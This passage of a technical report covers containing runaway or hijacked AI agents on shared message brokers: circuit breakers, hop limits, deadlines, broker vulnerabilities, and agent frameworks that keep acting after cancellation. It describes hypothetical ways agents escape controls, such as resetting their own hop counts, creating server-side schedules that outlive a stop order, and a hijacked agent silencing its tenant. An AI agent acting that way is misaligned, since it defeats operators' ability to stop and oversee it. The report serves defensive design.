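Kora uses a simpler division into *cells*, groups of brokers that each serve some of the tenants. It places each new tenant in the less busy of two randomly chosen cells. If a tenant's flood overloads its brokers, tenants in other cells can keep working. Cells can also save resources, because each client connects to fewer brokers and can send its messages in larger batches. Povzner and colleagues tested this with four tenants on 24 brokers and measured a cluster load of 53% with cells of six brokers, compared with 73% without cells.

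### When the broker's own isolation fails

All of these methods rely on the broker's software to keep tenants apart, so a flaw in that software can let one tenant affect another. In April 2025, NATS's *missing access controls for JS API in multi-tenancy* (2025) disclosed that the server did not properly check certain administrative requests. A user who could manage streams in one account could also perform some actions on streams in any other account, and at least one of these actions could destroy data. The flaw went back to version 2.2.0, and operators could fix it only by upgrading.

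More flaws came to light in 2026. In March, NATS (2026) reported that a user with permission to restore one stream from a backup could affect others. In June, another NATS (2026) advisory described a configuration in which users could read messages that a rule should have blocked. Quotas were also flawed: according to NewReleases' *github nats-io/nats-server v2.11.15*, extremely large storage reservations could exceed an account's limits until the developers fixed the fault in March. NewReleases' *github nats-io/nats-server v2.14.6-RC.1* lists a later fix for servers that could confuse tiers when enforcing consumer limits.

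Tenant quotas don't protect against flaws that let someone without a login crash the whole server, because the attacker doesn't need to be a tenant. *CVE-2026-58250 golang-github-nats-io-streaming-server* (Choi, 2026) records one such flaw in NATS servers with a certain configuration, and NATS's own list of advisories includes two similar cases from March.

A project that looks for flaws and publishes them will have a longer list of advisories, so the number of advisories doesn't show that NATS is less secure than other brokers. The danger comes mainly from an attacker who has taken over an agent and can send any request the agent's permissions allow, since a looping agent is unlikely to trigger most of these flaws by accident. An attacker needed permission to manage streams to exploit the 2025 flaw, so agents that only publish and read messages should not have that permission. Operators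 also have to upgrade regularly. According to NATS, the project releases a new minor version about every six months and patches only the latest two, so each version gets fixes for roughly a year.

### A separate broker for each tenant

The strongest isolation is a separate broker for each tenant, on its own servers. A flood then can't reach another tenant's disks, memory or control plane, even if the broker software has a flaw that lets one account interfere with another. Confluent sells dedicated clusters to customers who need strict isolation.

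On the example platform, giving each of the 20 tenants a broker with three servers would require 60 servers instead of three. The servers could be smaller, but each broker would need its own spare capacity, which the other tenants couldn't use. If every tenant must be able to publish 1,500 messages a second, the 20 brokers need a combined capacity of 30,000 messages a second, 50% more than the shared broker's, and normal traffic would use only 17% of it. The operator would also have to monitor and upgrade 20 brokers.

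A cheaper compromise is to keep most tenants on the shared broker and move only the riskiest to their own brokers, such as a tenant whose agents write and run their own programs. The operator should also block each agent's network access to brokers its tenant doesn't use. Otherwise a hijacked agent could still exploit a flaw that requires no login, and if all 20 brokers run the same version, it could crash them all.

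## Can consumer lag trip a circuit breaker safely?

A circuit breaker stops traffic when consumers fall too far behind. It can cut off a flood within seconds, even where nobody has set a publish limit. But lag also rises when consumers are slow or broken, so a breaker that reacts to lag alone will sometimes stop producers that are publishing normally. A safer breaker also checks how much each agent publishes and stops only the agent causing the flood.

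### How Kafka and JetStream measure lag

Kafka numbers the messages in each partition, and consumers regularly *commit* the number they have reached. According to Apache Kafka's *KIP-1226 Introducing Share Partition Lag Persistence and Retrieval*, lag is the newest message's number minus the committed one. This subtraction doesn't work for Kafka's newer share groups, in which several consumers take messages from one partition and may finish them out of order. For these groups, Kafka counts the messages from the oldest unfinished one to the newest, excluding those already processed. If the oldest unfinished message is number 2, the newest is number 10, and consumers have processed numbers 5 and 6, the lag is 10 − 2 + 1 − 2 = 7.

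NATS's *JetStream health* defines lag as the number of messages in a stream that the broker hasn't yet delivered to the consumer. This excludes messages in flight, which the consumer has received but not yet acknowledged. Das (2026), in *Configuration-Induced Delivery Failures in NATS JetStream*, gives a default limit of 1,000 messages in flight. If a tenant's 50 agents together complete 10 to 50 model calls a second, they would need 20 to 100 seconds to finish 1,000 one-call tasks, and JetStream could report no lag during that time. A breaker for agents should therefore add the number of messages in flight to the lag.

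A stream with a size limit can also hide lag. If the broker deletes the oldest messages when the stream is full, the lag it reports can't exceed the number of messages the stream holds. In a test reported in *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026), a producer published 2,000 messages to a JetStream stream limited to 500 before the consumer connected. The stream kept only the last 500, and the producer got no errors. On a stream limited to 20,000 messages, a breaker set to trip at a lag of 24,000 might never trip.

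### Why time and growth matter more than the count

Lag counted in messages is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the consumers work. In *Kafka Consumer Lag Is the Wrong Metric*, Manterola Lasa compares a consumer group that was 20,000 messages but only 2 seconds behind with another that was a few hundred messages but 4.5 seconds behind. Manterola Lasa works for WarpStream, which sells a Kafka replacement that reports lag in time, but the argument applies to any broker.

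In this approach, lag is the age of the next unread message. If that message arrived at 3:10 and it is now 3:20, the consumer is 10 minutes behind. The lag keeps rising until a consumer reads the message, even if all producers and consumers have stopped.

Message age is slow to reveal a sudden flood, though, because it measures how long the oldest message has waited, not how long a new one will wait. The runaway agent on the example platform publishes 3,000 messages a second, so 3,250 a second arrive for its tenant's consumers, which can process only 400. By the time the oldest unread message is 60 seconds old, 195,000 messages have piled up, which is more than eight minutes of work. Dividing the backlog by the consumers' processing rate gives a much earlier warning. The backlog grows by 2,850 messages a second, so it reaches 60 seconds of work, or 24,000 messages, in about 8 seconds.

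The tenant would also have a backlog of 24,000 if it stopped its consumers for 96 seconds to update them. The two cases differ in how fast the backlog grows. Even with the consumers stopped, it can grow only as fast as producers publish, which is normally 250 messages a second, so growth of 2,850 a second means that someone is publishing far more than usual. Slow growth is ambiguous, because growth of 50 a second could come from a program publishing 200 extra messages a second or from consumers slowing from 400 messages a second to 200.

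Burrow, LinkedIn's monitoring tool for Kafka, judges consumers by the trend in their lag, without a fixed threshold. According to Burrow's *Consumer Lag Evaluation Rules*, it looks at the last ten commits, which cover about 10 minutes if consumers commit once a minute. It warns that a consumer is slow if the lag never falls in that window, but reports no problem if the lag was zero at any point. This avoids many false alarms but is far too slow for a breaker, because after 10 minutes the flood has left a backlog of 1.7 million messages. If consumers committed every second, the window would shrink to about ten seconds.

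### The three states of a breaker

Software engineers mostly use circuit breakers for direct calls. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes a proxy that counts failed requests. While the breaker is *closed*, requests pass through. If too many fail within a set time, the breaker *opens* and rejects every request immediately, which gives the failing service time to recover. After a waiting period it becomes *half-open* and lets a few test requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if any fail.

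On a broker, the breaker can run in the gateway through which agents publish, and react to lag instead of failed requests. On the example platform it could work like this:

1. **Closed:** The gateway passes on all messages and checks the tenant's backlog every second. If the backlog reaches 24,000, the breaker opens.
2. **Open:** The gateway refuses messages from whatever the breaker has stopped, and its error states how long to wait.
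3. **Half-open:** Once the backlog is nearly gone, the gateway accepts a few messages a second as a test, and the breaker then closes or opens again.

The breaker should stay open long enough for the consumers to clear the backlog. If the gateway stops only the runaway agent, the consumers can work through the backlog at 150 messages a second, which takes 160 seconds. If the breaker closed after 60 seconds, 15,000 messages would still be waiting, and the agent could return the backlog to the threshold in about 3 seconds. Microsoft suggests lengthening the wait if the fault persists, and giving administrators a manual override.

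Test traffic is also less informative on a broker. A direct call succeeds or fails, but a broker accepts nearly every message, and 20 test messages a second from a runaway agent wouldn't make the lag grow. The agent's attempts to publish should therefore all be counted, not just the messages the gateway lets through, because an agent that still makes 3,000 attempts a second hasn't recovered.

Microsoft warns that circuit breakers may not suit message-driven systems, which can often set failed messages aside and deal with them later. This objection is reasonable for failed messages, but a flood can consist entirely of valid ones. The best argument for a breaker is its speed. *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, estimates that an operator may need about 30 minutes to respond to a sudden surge, find its cause and stop it. In that time, the runaway agent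 would create a backlog of over 5 million messages, which would take 9.5 hours to clear.

A circuit breaker is mainly useful when a publish limit is missing or too high. An agent limited to 20 messages a second can't create this backlog by itself, and a tenant limited to 500 a second would need four minutes to reach the threshold.

### Whom should the breaker stop?

An open breaker can stop one agent, one topic or a whole tenant.

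| What the breaker stops | Time to clear 24,000 messages | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|
| The runaway agent | 160 seconds | Nobody |
| The topic it publishes to | 60 to 160 seconds | Every agent that publishes to that topic |
| The whole tenant | 60 seconds | The tenant's other 49 agents |

Stopping the whole tenant only postpones work. During those 60 seconds, the tenant would normally have published 15,000 messages. If the agents publish them afterwards, the consumers need another 100 seconds to process them, so the total is again 160 seconds.

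Circuit breakers often stop too much. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, gives the example of a database split into three parts by the first letter of a customer's name. If the part for A to H is overloaded, a single breaker for the whole database can either open and cut off customers whose data is still available, or stay closed and do nothing about the overload.

*Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes an outage at Audible, the audiobook company. Data about a popular audiobook was missing, and the app and its users kept retrying until the service ran out of capacity. A breaker for that one audiobook could have prevented the outage, but a breaker covering all audiobook requests would have caused an outage itself. This supports giving each agent on a broker its own breaker.

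To stop the right agent, the gateway needs a record of which agent published each message. Lag can't provide this, because it measures only how far behind a consumer is. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, AWS services identify each caller and attach that information to a message before queuing it. A gateway can do the same and count each agent's messages over, say, the last 30 seconds. The runaway agent would account for 92% of its tenant's messages. If the flood came from many agents within their limits, no single agent would stand out in this way.

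An agent that publishes ten tasks a second, each of which needs 20 model calls, can overwhelm the reviewers while its message count looks almost normal. The record should therefore also include how much consumer time each agent's tasks take.

Averages and totals can mislead in the same way. AWS's *Amazon SQS fair queues* explains that one tenant's surge can increase the whole queue's backlog while most other tenants are unaffected, so SQS also reports figures for the quiet tenants alone. A breaker that read only the total might stop unaffected tenants.

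### Backpressure slows producers instead of stopping them

A breaker stops traffic completely, whereas backpressure can reduce it gradually. The Amazon Builders' Library suggests lowering a customer's publish limit as its backlog grows. If the limit halved each time the backlog doubled, an agent allowed 20 messages a second at a backlog of 6,000 would get 10 at 12,000 and 5, its normal rate, at 24,000. Healthy agents could keep working, without the sudden return of traffic that can follow when a breaker closes. But a runaway agent could keep publishing at 5 messages a second, so an operator may still want a breaker to stop it entirely.

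NATS briefly delays fast producers when the server is sending messages directly to a subscriber that reads too slowly and unsent data piles up in the server's memory. This form of backpressure is called the *stall gate*. If the subscriber stays too slow, the server disconnects it. According to Synadia's *NATS Stalled Clients*, the default limit for a single write is 10 seconds. A subscriber that listens to many topics through a wildcard is especially likely to fall behind, because it receives their combined traffic.

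In January 2025, GitHub user jing-flowdesk asked in *Making the producer stalling configurable* for an option to turn off the stall gate, so that slow subscribers would miss messages instead of delaying producers. A NATS maintainer replied that the gate keeps the server from running out of memory, and that running out could lose all the messages anyway. NATS added the option soon afterwards in *Release v2.10.26-RC.3*. Turning the gate off suits status updates better than tasks, unless a stream also stores the tasks.

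Even if the server delivers every message, the subscriber may lose some. According to NATS's *Slow Consumers*, the Go client library stores up to 500,000 unprocessed messages or 64 megabytes for each subscription, whichever comes first, then drops the rest. A subscriber that receives 3,250 messages of 2 kilobytes a second and handles only 400 of them would reach 64 megabytes in about 11 seconds. Without an error handler, its developer may not notice the loss.

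The stall gate doesn't help when agents fetch stored messages from a stream at their own pace. Synadia recommends fetching this way because it avoids stalls, but it also lets producers keep filling the stream at full speed while the lag grows. A publish limit or a breaker then has to provide the backpressure.

### When the consumers are at fault

Many ordinary faults increase lag. The Amazon Builders' Library explains one with Little's law, under which the average number of jobs in progress equals the arrival rate times the average time per job. If 100 messages arrive each second and each takes 0.1 seconds, a server handles 10 at once. If a slow database raises the time to 10 seconds, it would have to handle 1,000 at once to keep up. A slow model provider would have the same effect on agents. If it halved the example tenant's capacity to 200 messages a second, the backlog would reach 24,000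 in eight minutes even though every producer behaved normally.

Badly chosen settings can also slow consumers. Das examined 89 public code repositories that use JetStream. In 46% of them, the confirmation timer was 30 seconds or less and the code did not signal to the broker that a long task was still running, so agents could receive tasks that others were already working on. Of the 67 repositories that limited messages in flight, 28 allowed fewer than 64, which can leave consumers idle while messages wait.

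Several readings together can usually separate these faults from a flood:

| What the operator sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lag grows, and one agent publishes far more than usual | Flood | Stop that agent |
| Lag grows while publishing stays normal and consumers take longer | Slow consumers | Find the delay or add consumers |
| Lag grows, no consumer asks for messages, and deliveries stop | Crashed consumers | Restart them |
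| Messages in flight stay at their limit | Stuck consumers, or a limit set too low | Check the consumers and the limit |
| Redeliveries stay high | Tasks that fail or outlast the timer | Set failing tasks aside or lengthen the timer |

If the consumers have crashed, refusing new tasks at the gateway may still help, because a planner that gets an error immediately can try something else. But the gateway should report in the error that the consumers are down, and it shouldn't treat the planner as a runaway agent.

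Das tested whether a software monitor could recognise such faults automatically. It checked JetStream every 3 seconds while Das introduced five kinds of configuration fault, 30 times each. The monitor found every fault, typically within 2 to 8 seconds, and raised no false alarms in 30 minutes of healthy operation. Simple alert rules based on standard JetStream metrics also caught most cases of four of the five kinds of fault. These results are encouraging, but Das ran the tests on a laptop with faults the monitor was designed to find, and didn't test a flood, a breaker or AI agents.

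Frequent checks can also slow the broker. Das's monitor, checking every 5 seconds, makes about 14 requests a second for 50 consumers on 10 streams. On the example platform, if each of the 1,000 agents had its own consumer and each tenant had one stream, the monitor would make 208 requests a second, slightly more than the 200 that can measurably slow a busy NATS cluster. A breaker could instead read each server's monitoring port, the standard exporter's data source according to NATS's *Prometheus & dashboards*.

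### Tripping the breaker on purpose

An attacker can exploit a breaker by slowing a consumer down. Liang lists manipulated lag among the typical signs of an attack on a stored log. Suppose an attacker hijacks one of a tenant's reviewers, and all of the tenant's messages go through the JetStream consumer that the reviewers share. The hijacked reviewer takes 1,000 messages and never confirms them, so JetStream stops delivering to the other reviewers. The broker offers the messages again when their timers run out, but the attacker can take them again. The backlog grows by 250 messages a second and reaches 24,000 after about 96 seconds. If the breaker then stops the whole tenant, the attacker has silenced all 50 agents without publishing a message.

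An attacker who can publish freely could trip the breaker even faster, with about 8 seconds of flooding. This would block the tenant from publishing for 60 seconds. If the attacker repeated this whenever the breaker closed, the tenant could publish only about 12% of the time.

With a separate breaker for each agent, the gateway stops an agent only when that agent publishes too much. A flooding agent then gets only itself stopped, and a hijacked reviewer can't get any other agent stopped. The reviewer can still delay tasks, so the operator should also limit how many unconfirmed tasks each agent may hold.

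Some messages, such as an order to stop an agent or a report that an agent is still running, need to get through even when a breaker is open. The operator can reserve a topic for them, with its own consumers and no breaker. This topic needs a strict publish limit, perhaps one message a second for each agent, or a runaway agent could flood it too. The gateway should also restrict which kinds of message may use the topic, since a hijacked agent could mark everything as urgent.

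An open breaker can divert ordinary messages to a separate queue instead of refusing them. Some Amazon systems move a customer's excess messages to such a queue and process them when consumers have time. If the breaker stops the wrong agent, that agent's work is then delayed rather than lost. The separate queue needs a storage quota because a flood can fill it too.

### More consumers can hide a flood

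Many platforms respond to lag by starting more consumers. Apache Kafka's design document for share groups mentions this use of its lag figures and names KEDA, a tool that scales programs automatically. Adding consumers is the right response to more real work, but in a flood it means processing useless messages faster. The example tenant would need about eight times its normal capacity to keep up with 3,250 messages a second. If it scaled that far, its lag would stay low and the breaker might never trip.

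The tenant would then pay for the flood. If one in ten of the runaway agent's 3,000 messages a second led to a model call that cost one cent, the flood would cost $3 a second, or $10,800 an hour. At 1 to 5 seconds per call, handling the calls would also take 300 to 1,500 extra agents. The operator should therefore cap the number of consumers and let an unusual publishing rate trip the breaker even when lag is low.

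Companies use circuit breakers for more than simple direct calls. Engineers at Slack built them into Checkpoint, a service that coordinates software builds and releases, to postpone or drop requests when other internal systems were under strain. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists circuit breakers among its defences against runaway agents but gives no measurements. There seems to be no published test of a breaker driven by consumer lag on a broker used by AI agents. Liang recommends that operators of security monitoring first record alerts without blocking anything, which would be sensible here too. A few weeks of records would show how often a routine restart or a slow model would have tripped the breaker.

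## How does expiry stop tasks and message chains that should have ended?

Rate limits, quotas and breakers restrict how much an agent can publish. Expiry ends work that has gone on too long or that nobody needs any more. An expiry time on each message clears old messages from a broker well, but it can't stop a loop, because every new message gets a new expiry time. For expiry to end a loop, each message has to inherit the deadline and step count of the message that triggered it.

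People use the term "time to live" (TTL) for three different limits:

| Limit | What it ends | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Message expiry | A message that is still waiting on the broker | The broker |
| Task deadline | Work that an agent or a tool is doing | The software that runs the agent or tool |
| Hop limit | A chain of messages that trigger one another | Whatever passes the messages on |

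### Messages that wait too long

NATS has let producers set an expiry time for a single message since version 2.11, which Synadia's *What's new in NATS Server v2.11 release* (2025) announced in April 2025. Earlier limits applied only to whole streams, according to Synadia's *NATS 2.11*. According to NATS's *Per-message TTL*, the producer adds a header with a period of at least one second, which starts when the server stores the message. When the period ends, the server deletes the message, whether or not a consumer has read it. If the stream also has an age limit, the earlier expiry applies.

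The operator has to turn this feature on for each stream and can't turn it off again. A stream without it rejects any message that has the header, and a producer that doesn't ask for a receipt won't notice the rejection. A producer can also write "never" in the header, which keeps the message even beyond the stream's age limit. A runaway agent could fill a stream with such messages, so a gateway should set the header instead of leaving it to producers.

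In MQTT 5, a message without an expiry time never expires. The OASIS standard requires the server to delete a subscriber's copy of a message if its time runs out before delivery starts. Otherwise, the server sends the message with its remaining time, so a message with 60 seconds to live that waits for 45 arrives with 15. The receiving agent could use those 15 seconds as the limit for whatever it publishes next, but the standard doesn't require this.

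Expiry shortens the recovery from a flood. Suppose every message on the example platform expires after 60 seconds, and the runaway agent again publishes 3,000 messages a second for 10 minutes. The tenant's stream then holds at most 60 seconds of traffic, or 195,000 messages, compared with 1,710,000 without expiry. Once the operator stops the agent, the rest of the flood expires within a minute. By then 15,000 normal messages are waiting, and the consumers clear them in 100 seconds. Recovery takes 160 seconds in total, rather than 3 hours 10 minutes.

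But real tasks expire too. Once the oldest messages are 60 seconds old, about 88% of the tenant's real messages expire unread, the same share that a full stream would lose. The messages that consumers do receive are almost 60 seconds old, because consumers take the oldest first. If a planner stops waiting after 60 seconds and a review takes 20, nearly every result arrives too late. An expiry time of less than 40 seconds would prevent this waste.

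A short expiry time can also delete messages that healthy consumers still need, and NATS advises operators to allow for the lag of their slowest healthy consumer. If a tenant stopped its consumers for a minute to update them and messages expired after 40 seconds, it would lose 5,000 messages even without a flood.

### Why a loop never expires

Message expiry limits how long each message can wait, so it doesn't stop a chain in which every message is answered promptly. If two agents answer each other every 5 seconds and their messages expire after 60 seconds, no message waits long enough to expire, and the loop can run for years.

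A single deadline for the whole chain limits how long it can run. The first message carries a fixed expiry time, such as 10:01:00, and every later message must carry the same time or an earlier one. If the chain began at 10:00:00 and each step takes 5 seconds, it ends after 12 steps. A deadline is much less effective against a program that publishes without waiting for a model, because at 5 milliseconds a step, 12,000 steps fit into the same minute.

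A chain therefore needs a hop limit as well. Each message carries the number of steps since the chain began, and a gateway refuses any message above the limit. If every message triggers m others, a limit of h hops allows this many messages in total:

1 + m + m² + … + mʰ = (mʰ⁺¹ − 1) / (m − 1)

The formula doesn't work for m = 1, where the total is h + 1. If each message triggers three more, a limit of 8 hops allows (3⁹ − 1)/2 = 9,841 messages, and a limit of 4 allows (3⁵ − 1)/2 = 121.

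| Messages that each message triggers | Limit of 4 hops | Limit of 8 hops | Limit of 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 511 | 131,071 |
| 3 | 121 | 9,841 | 64,570,081 |

The example tenant's consumers can handle another 150 messages a second. That is enough for one new chain of 121 messages every second, but a single chain of 9,841 would use all their spare capacity for more than a minute. When each message triggers three more, lowering the limit by one hop removes about two thirds of the messages, because that is the share sent in the last step.

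Almost any hop limit stops a simple loop between two agents, but only a low one stops a chain that branches. A low limit also blocks useful work. If a programmer agent sends its code to a reviewer and gets it back three times, that alone uses six hops.

The platform could instead limit the total number of messages in a chain. It could give the first message a budget of 121, including that message, and divide the remaining 120 among the messages it triggers, so that three of them get 40 each. The chain could then never exceed 121 messages, however it branched. But one branch may run out while another leaves its share unused. A small shared reserve, like the one in *Bounded Autonomy*, would reduce this problem.

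### Who sets the deadline and counts the hops?

An agent that writes its own hop count can reset it to zero, by mistake or because an attacker told it to. Several designs from 2026 therefore leave such limits to software outside the agent. These designs deal with *delegation*, in which one agent hands part of its task and its permissions to another.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings at the start of a session, including one on the depth of delegation and one on computing cost. The agent can't negotiate them, and they can only fall from one agent to the next. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly gives each permission a finite lifetime, which an agent can shorten but not extend when it passes the permission on. Long jobs need a controller to renew the permission at intervals, which gives the platform regular opportunities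 to stop a runaway agent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) also gives each delegation an expiry time, along with a record of its parent and a way to revoke it.

*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, puts an agent's permissions in a signed token that by default allows at most three delegations. If an agent tries to extend the token's expiry time, the token fails verification. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), each agent checks that the original deadline hasn't passed and that the step number matches the message's place in a signed record of the chain. These checks need no central server, but two hijacked agents could skip them when passing messages to each other.

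A limit on delegation doesn't necessarily limit messages, because an agent at a permitted depth can still publish thousands of them. On a broker, the gateway that enforces publish limits could also keep the deadline and the hop count:

1. When a person or a scheduled job starts a chain, the gateway gives the first message an identifier, a deadline and a hop count of 0.
2. When it delivers a message to an agent, it records which chain the agent is now working on.
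3. When the agent publishes, the gateway copies the identifier and the deadline, adds 1 to the hop count, and overwrites anything the agent wrote in those fields.
4. If the deadline has passed or the count is above the limit, it refuses the message.

The third step is difficult if an agent works on several tasks at once, because the gateway can't determine which of them led to a new message. The gateway could give each agent only one task at a time, or it could apply the earliest deadline and the highest hop count among the agent's current tasks. The second option would sometimes stop a task that was still within its own limits.

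The gateway must also restrict who can start a chain, or a runaway agent could start a new one with every message. Recurring schedules, which NATS added in version 2.14, could get around this restriction. According to Synadia, a recurring schedule stays in the stream and the server keeps publishing messages from it. If an agent created one, the messages could continue after the operator had stopped the agent, and each might look like the start of a new chain. The operator has to turn schedules on for each stream, and it is usually better to leave them off for streams that agents write to.

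*LCM* (2026) proposes a way to prevent endless delegation without a fixed depth limit. The problem arises when an agent hands its entire task to a *sub-agent* (an agent started by another agent), which hands it on again, so that no agent ever does any work. *LCM* therefore requires a sub-agent that delegates further to declare which part of the task it is handing over and which part it will do itself. It argues that the chain must end because the work has to shrink at each level, and it reports no runaway delegation in its tests.

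The argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent could satisfy the rule by keeping only 1% of the work. If every agent did so, 37% of the work would be left after 100 levels. The rule also doesn't apply when an agent splits its task into parallel parts, which is how a chain grows fastest. The rule would be useful alongside a hop limit but shouldn't replace one.

### Loop detection in AWS Lambda and on the web

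AWS Lambda already enforces a hop limit on functions, the programs it runs. A function that reads from a queue may mistakenly write its result to the same queue, which starts it again. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, such a loop can use up all the capacity in a customer's account and so deny service to the customer's other functions. Lambda stops a chain after about 16 runs of the same function. This protection is on by default, and AWS (2026) extended it to all commercial regions in August.

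AWS Lambda stops recursive loops by counting how many times a function has run in a chain of messages, as Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande explain in *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*. Each message has a header containing this count and a code that identifies the function. When the function sends a message, AWS's software library raises the count. Lambda reads the count before it starts the function again, and refuses to start it if the count is too high.

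The design has weaknesses that a broker operator should avoid. Lambda uses the highest count in a batch of messages and drops the whole batch if that count is too high, so one looping message can block harmless ones. The queue then offers the dropped messages again until they reach its retry limit, when it can move them to a separate queue for failed messages. AWS warns customers not to let the same function read from that queue, because this can create another loop. The warning email can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive, although a count of refused runs is available immediately.

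The protection also depends partly on the program it is supposed to control. The count rises only if the function uses a recent version of AWS's library. An agent that wrote its own network requests could leave the header out, so the limit protects much better against mistakes than against attacks. Lambda also can't detect a loop that passes through an unsupported service, such as the DynamoDB database, and its limit is too high for chains that branch. If each run wrote three messages back to the queue, about 21.5 million runs could happen before every branch reached 16.

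Content delivery networks (CDNs), which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, have a similar problem when they forward requests to each other. A request may return to the first network, by accident or through an attack, and then circulate forever. *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)* (Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan, 2019), an internet standard also known as RFC 8586, defines a header called CDN-Loop to stop this. Each network should add its own name to the header of every request it generates or forwards. If a network receives a request that already carries its name, the request has come back.

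This method detects a loop the first time a request returns, without waiting for a sixteenth round. It also works between companies, because each company only has to recognise its own name. Agents can't use it unchanged, since a programmer and a reviewer may have good reason to exchange the same code several times. A gateway could instead record how often a chain has visited each agent, as Lambda does for functions, and stop the chain after fewer visits, such as four.

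### Why an agent keeps working after its task has expired

When a message expires, the broker deletes its copy. An agent that has already received the message keeps working on it, because NATS and MQTT have no control over what a consumer does.

In the Model Context Protocol, work on a task doesn't have to stop when its TTL expires either. The protocol moved long-running tasks into an official extension in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server that runs the tool sets the TTL, counted from the task's creation, and can later change it or make it unlimited. When the TTL expires, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it, but isn't required to. Similarly, the server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but may finish the work anyway.

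Vaswani (2026) explains in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* that the client used to send the time to live (TTL), and now the server returns it. A platform therefore needs its own deadline, because it can no longer shorten a tool's task by editing the agent's request.

Many developers would rely on the stop functions of their agent framework, the software library that runs the agent's loop. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these functions in six popular frameworks, using small programs without a language model. In each test, Khan cancelled the run or let its deadline pass when a tool was about to perform an action, then checked whether the action still happened after the framework had reported that the run was over.

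| Framework | Did the action happen after cancellation? | Did it happen after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes, if the tool ran in a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, if the tool ran in a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, if the tool ran in a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, if the tool ran in a separate thread | No, and it refuses to set a timeout for tools it can't interrupt |
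| CrewAI | Yes, if the tool ran in a separate thread | It reported the timeout only after the action had happened |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes |

A *thread* is a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. The framework can stop waiting for a thread but usually can't interrupt it. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout function for a whole run, so Khan used the programming language's. The results were the same in at least three separate environments. They show that these failures can happen, but not how often. Khan also found 13 public reports of stop functions that failed, two of them about cancellation.

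Pausing an agent for human approval was no safer. In all five frameworks that can pause before an action, a second action from the same step went ahead while the human was still deciding. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models, on tasks that Khan chose to provoke the problem.

Khan ranks the failures of cancellation and timeouts as less serious than this one, because only the one action in progress still goes ahead. That ranking is reasonable if the action is sending an email or making a payment, but on a broker it could be starting a program that publishes 3,000 messages a second.

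A tool can stop properly if it regularly checks whether it should. Khan also tested Temporal, a system that records the steps of long jobs so that they can resume after a crash. A tool that regularly reported back to Temporal detected the cancellation and did nothing more, while the same tool without these reports completed its action.

Khan's solution is SoundGate, a gate outside the framework that must approve every action that affects the outside world. Once someone cancels a run, SoundGate refuses that run's remaining actions. It let no action through too early in the same 1,200 runs, and added about a millisecond to each write. One machine handled about 12,000 approvals a second while keeping a permanent log, enough for the example platform's normal 5,000 messages but not for a flood that reaches the broker's limit of 20,000.

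The gate works only if every action has to pass through it. A publish gateway can do the same job for messages. When a task's deadline passes, the gateway should refuse any further messages from that task. The platform should also end the agent's process and any programs it started, because those programs may keep running after the agent's process ends.

A platform can also stop an agent before the deadline if the agent is no longer making progress. According to *Agent Mesh* (2026), delegated tasks mostly fail without an error, as the agent's actions keep succeeding but no longer change the outcome, so a breaker that counts errors would not trip. *Agent Mesh* therefore stops work after, for example, four identical tool calls. This would catch many loops early, but it needs an exception for agents that repeatedly check the status of a slow job.

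### When a timer makes agents repeat a task

The timer that a broker starts when it delivers a task can create extra work. Suppose a review takes 100 seconds, the timer is set to 30 seconds, and the reviewer doesn't signal that it is still working. The broker offers the task again after 30, 60 and 90 seconds. If three other reviewers are free, all four do the same review, and the tenant pays for it four times.

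This can start suddenly. With a 30-second timer, tasks that take 25 seconds cause no repeats. If the model provider slows down and the tasks take 35 seconds, agents start every task at least twice, which puts more load on a model that is already slow. The result is a *redelivery storm*, in which repeated tasks take up most of the consumers' time.

Repeats are even worse in a chain, because each copy of a task can trigger its own new messages. If an average message triggers 0.6 others, the chain soon dies out. If agents process every message twice, the average rises to 1.2 and the chain can grow without end. With three new messages per task and a limit of 4 hops, processing everything twice raises the total from 121 messages to 1,555. The hop limit doesn't prevent this, because the copies are at the same depth as the originals.

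A timer that is too short is one of the five configuration faults that Das's monitor, nats-lens, detected in all 30 rounds. The original comparison with the standard NATS exporter, which passes the broker's measurements to monitoring systems, made nats-lens look better than it was. Das had wrongly stated that the exporter couldn't report on individual consumers, which it can do if the operator enables that option. For a revised version, Das enabled it, wrote simple alert rules for the exporter's data, and ran ten more rounds for each fault.

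| Fault | Effect | Found by nats-lens | Found by simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The timer is shorter than the task | Agents repeat tasks | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| The stream deletes messages before a slow consumer reads them | Tasks disappear | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The limit on messages in flight is too low | Consumers sit idle | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Consumers keep rejecting the same messages | The broker keeps sending them again | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
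| Long tasks send no progress signals | Agents repeat tasks | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The rules missed only a few cases of the first three faults. These misses occurred because the test program sometimes deleted a consumer before the second measurement. An operator who already uses the exporter can therefore get most of the benefit from a few alert rules.

The rules can't detect missing progress signals, because the exporter doesn't report how long the timer is. The check in nats-lens raises an alarm when the timer is longer than 30 seconds and at least 90% of the permitted messages are in flight. It doesn't test whether any progress signals arrive, so a busy group of healthy agents could easily set it off.

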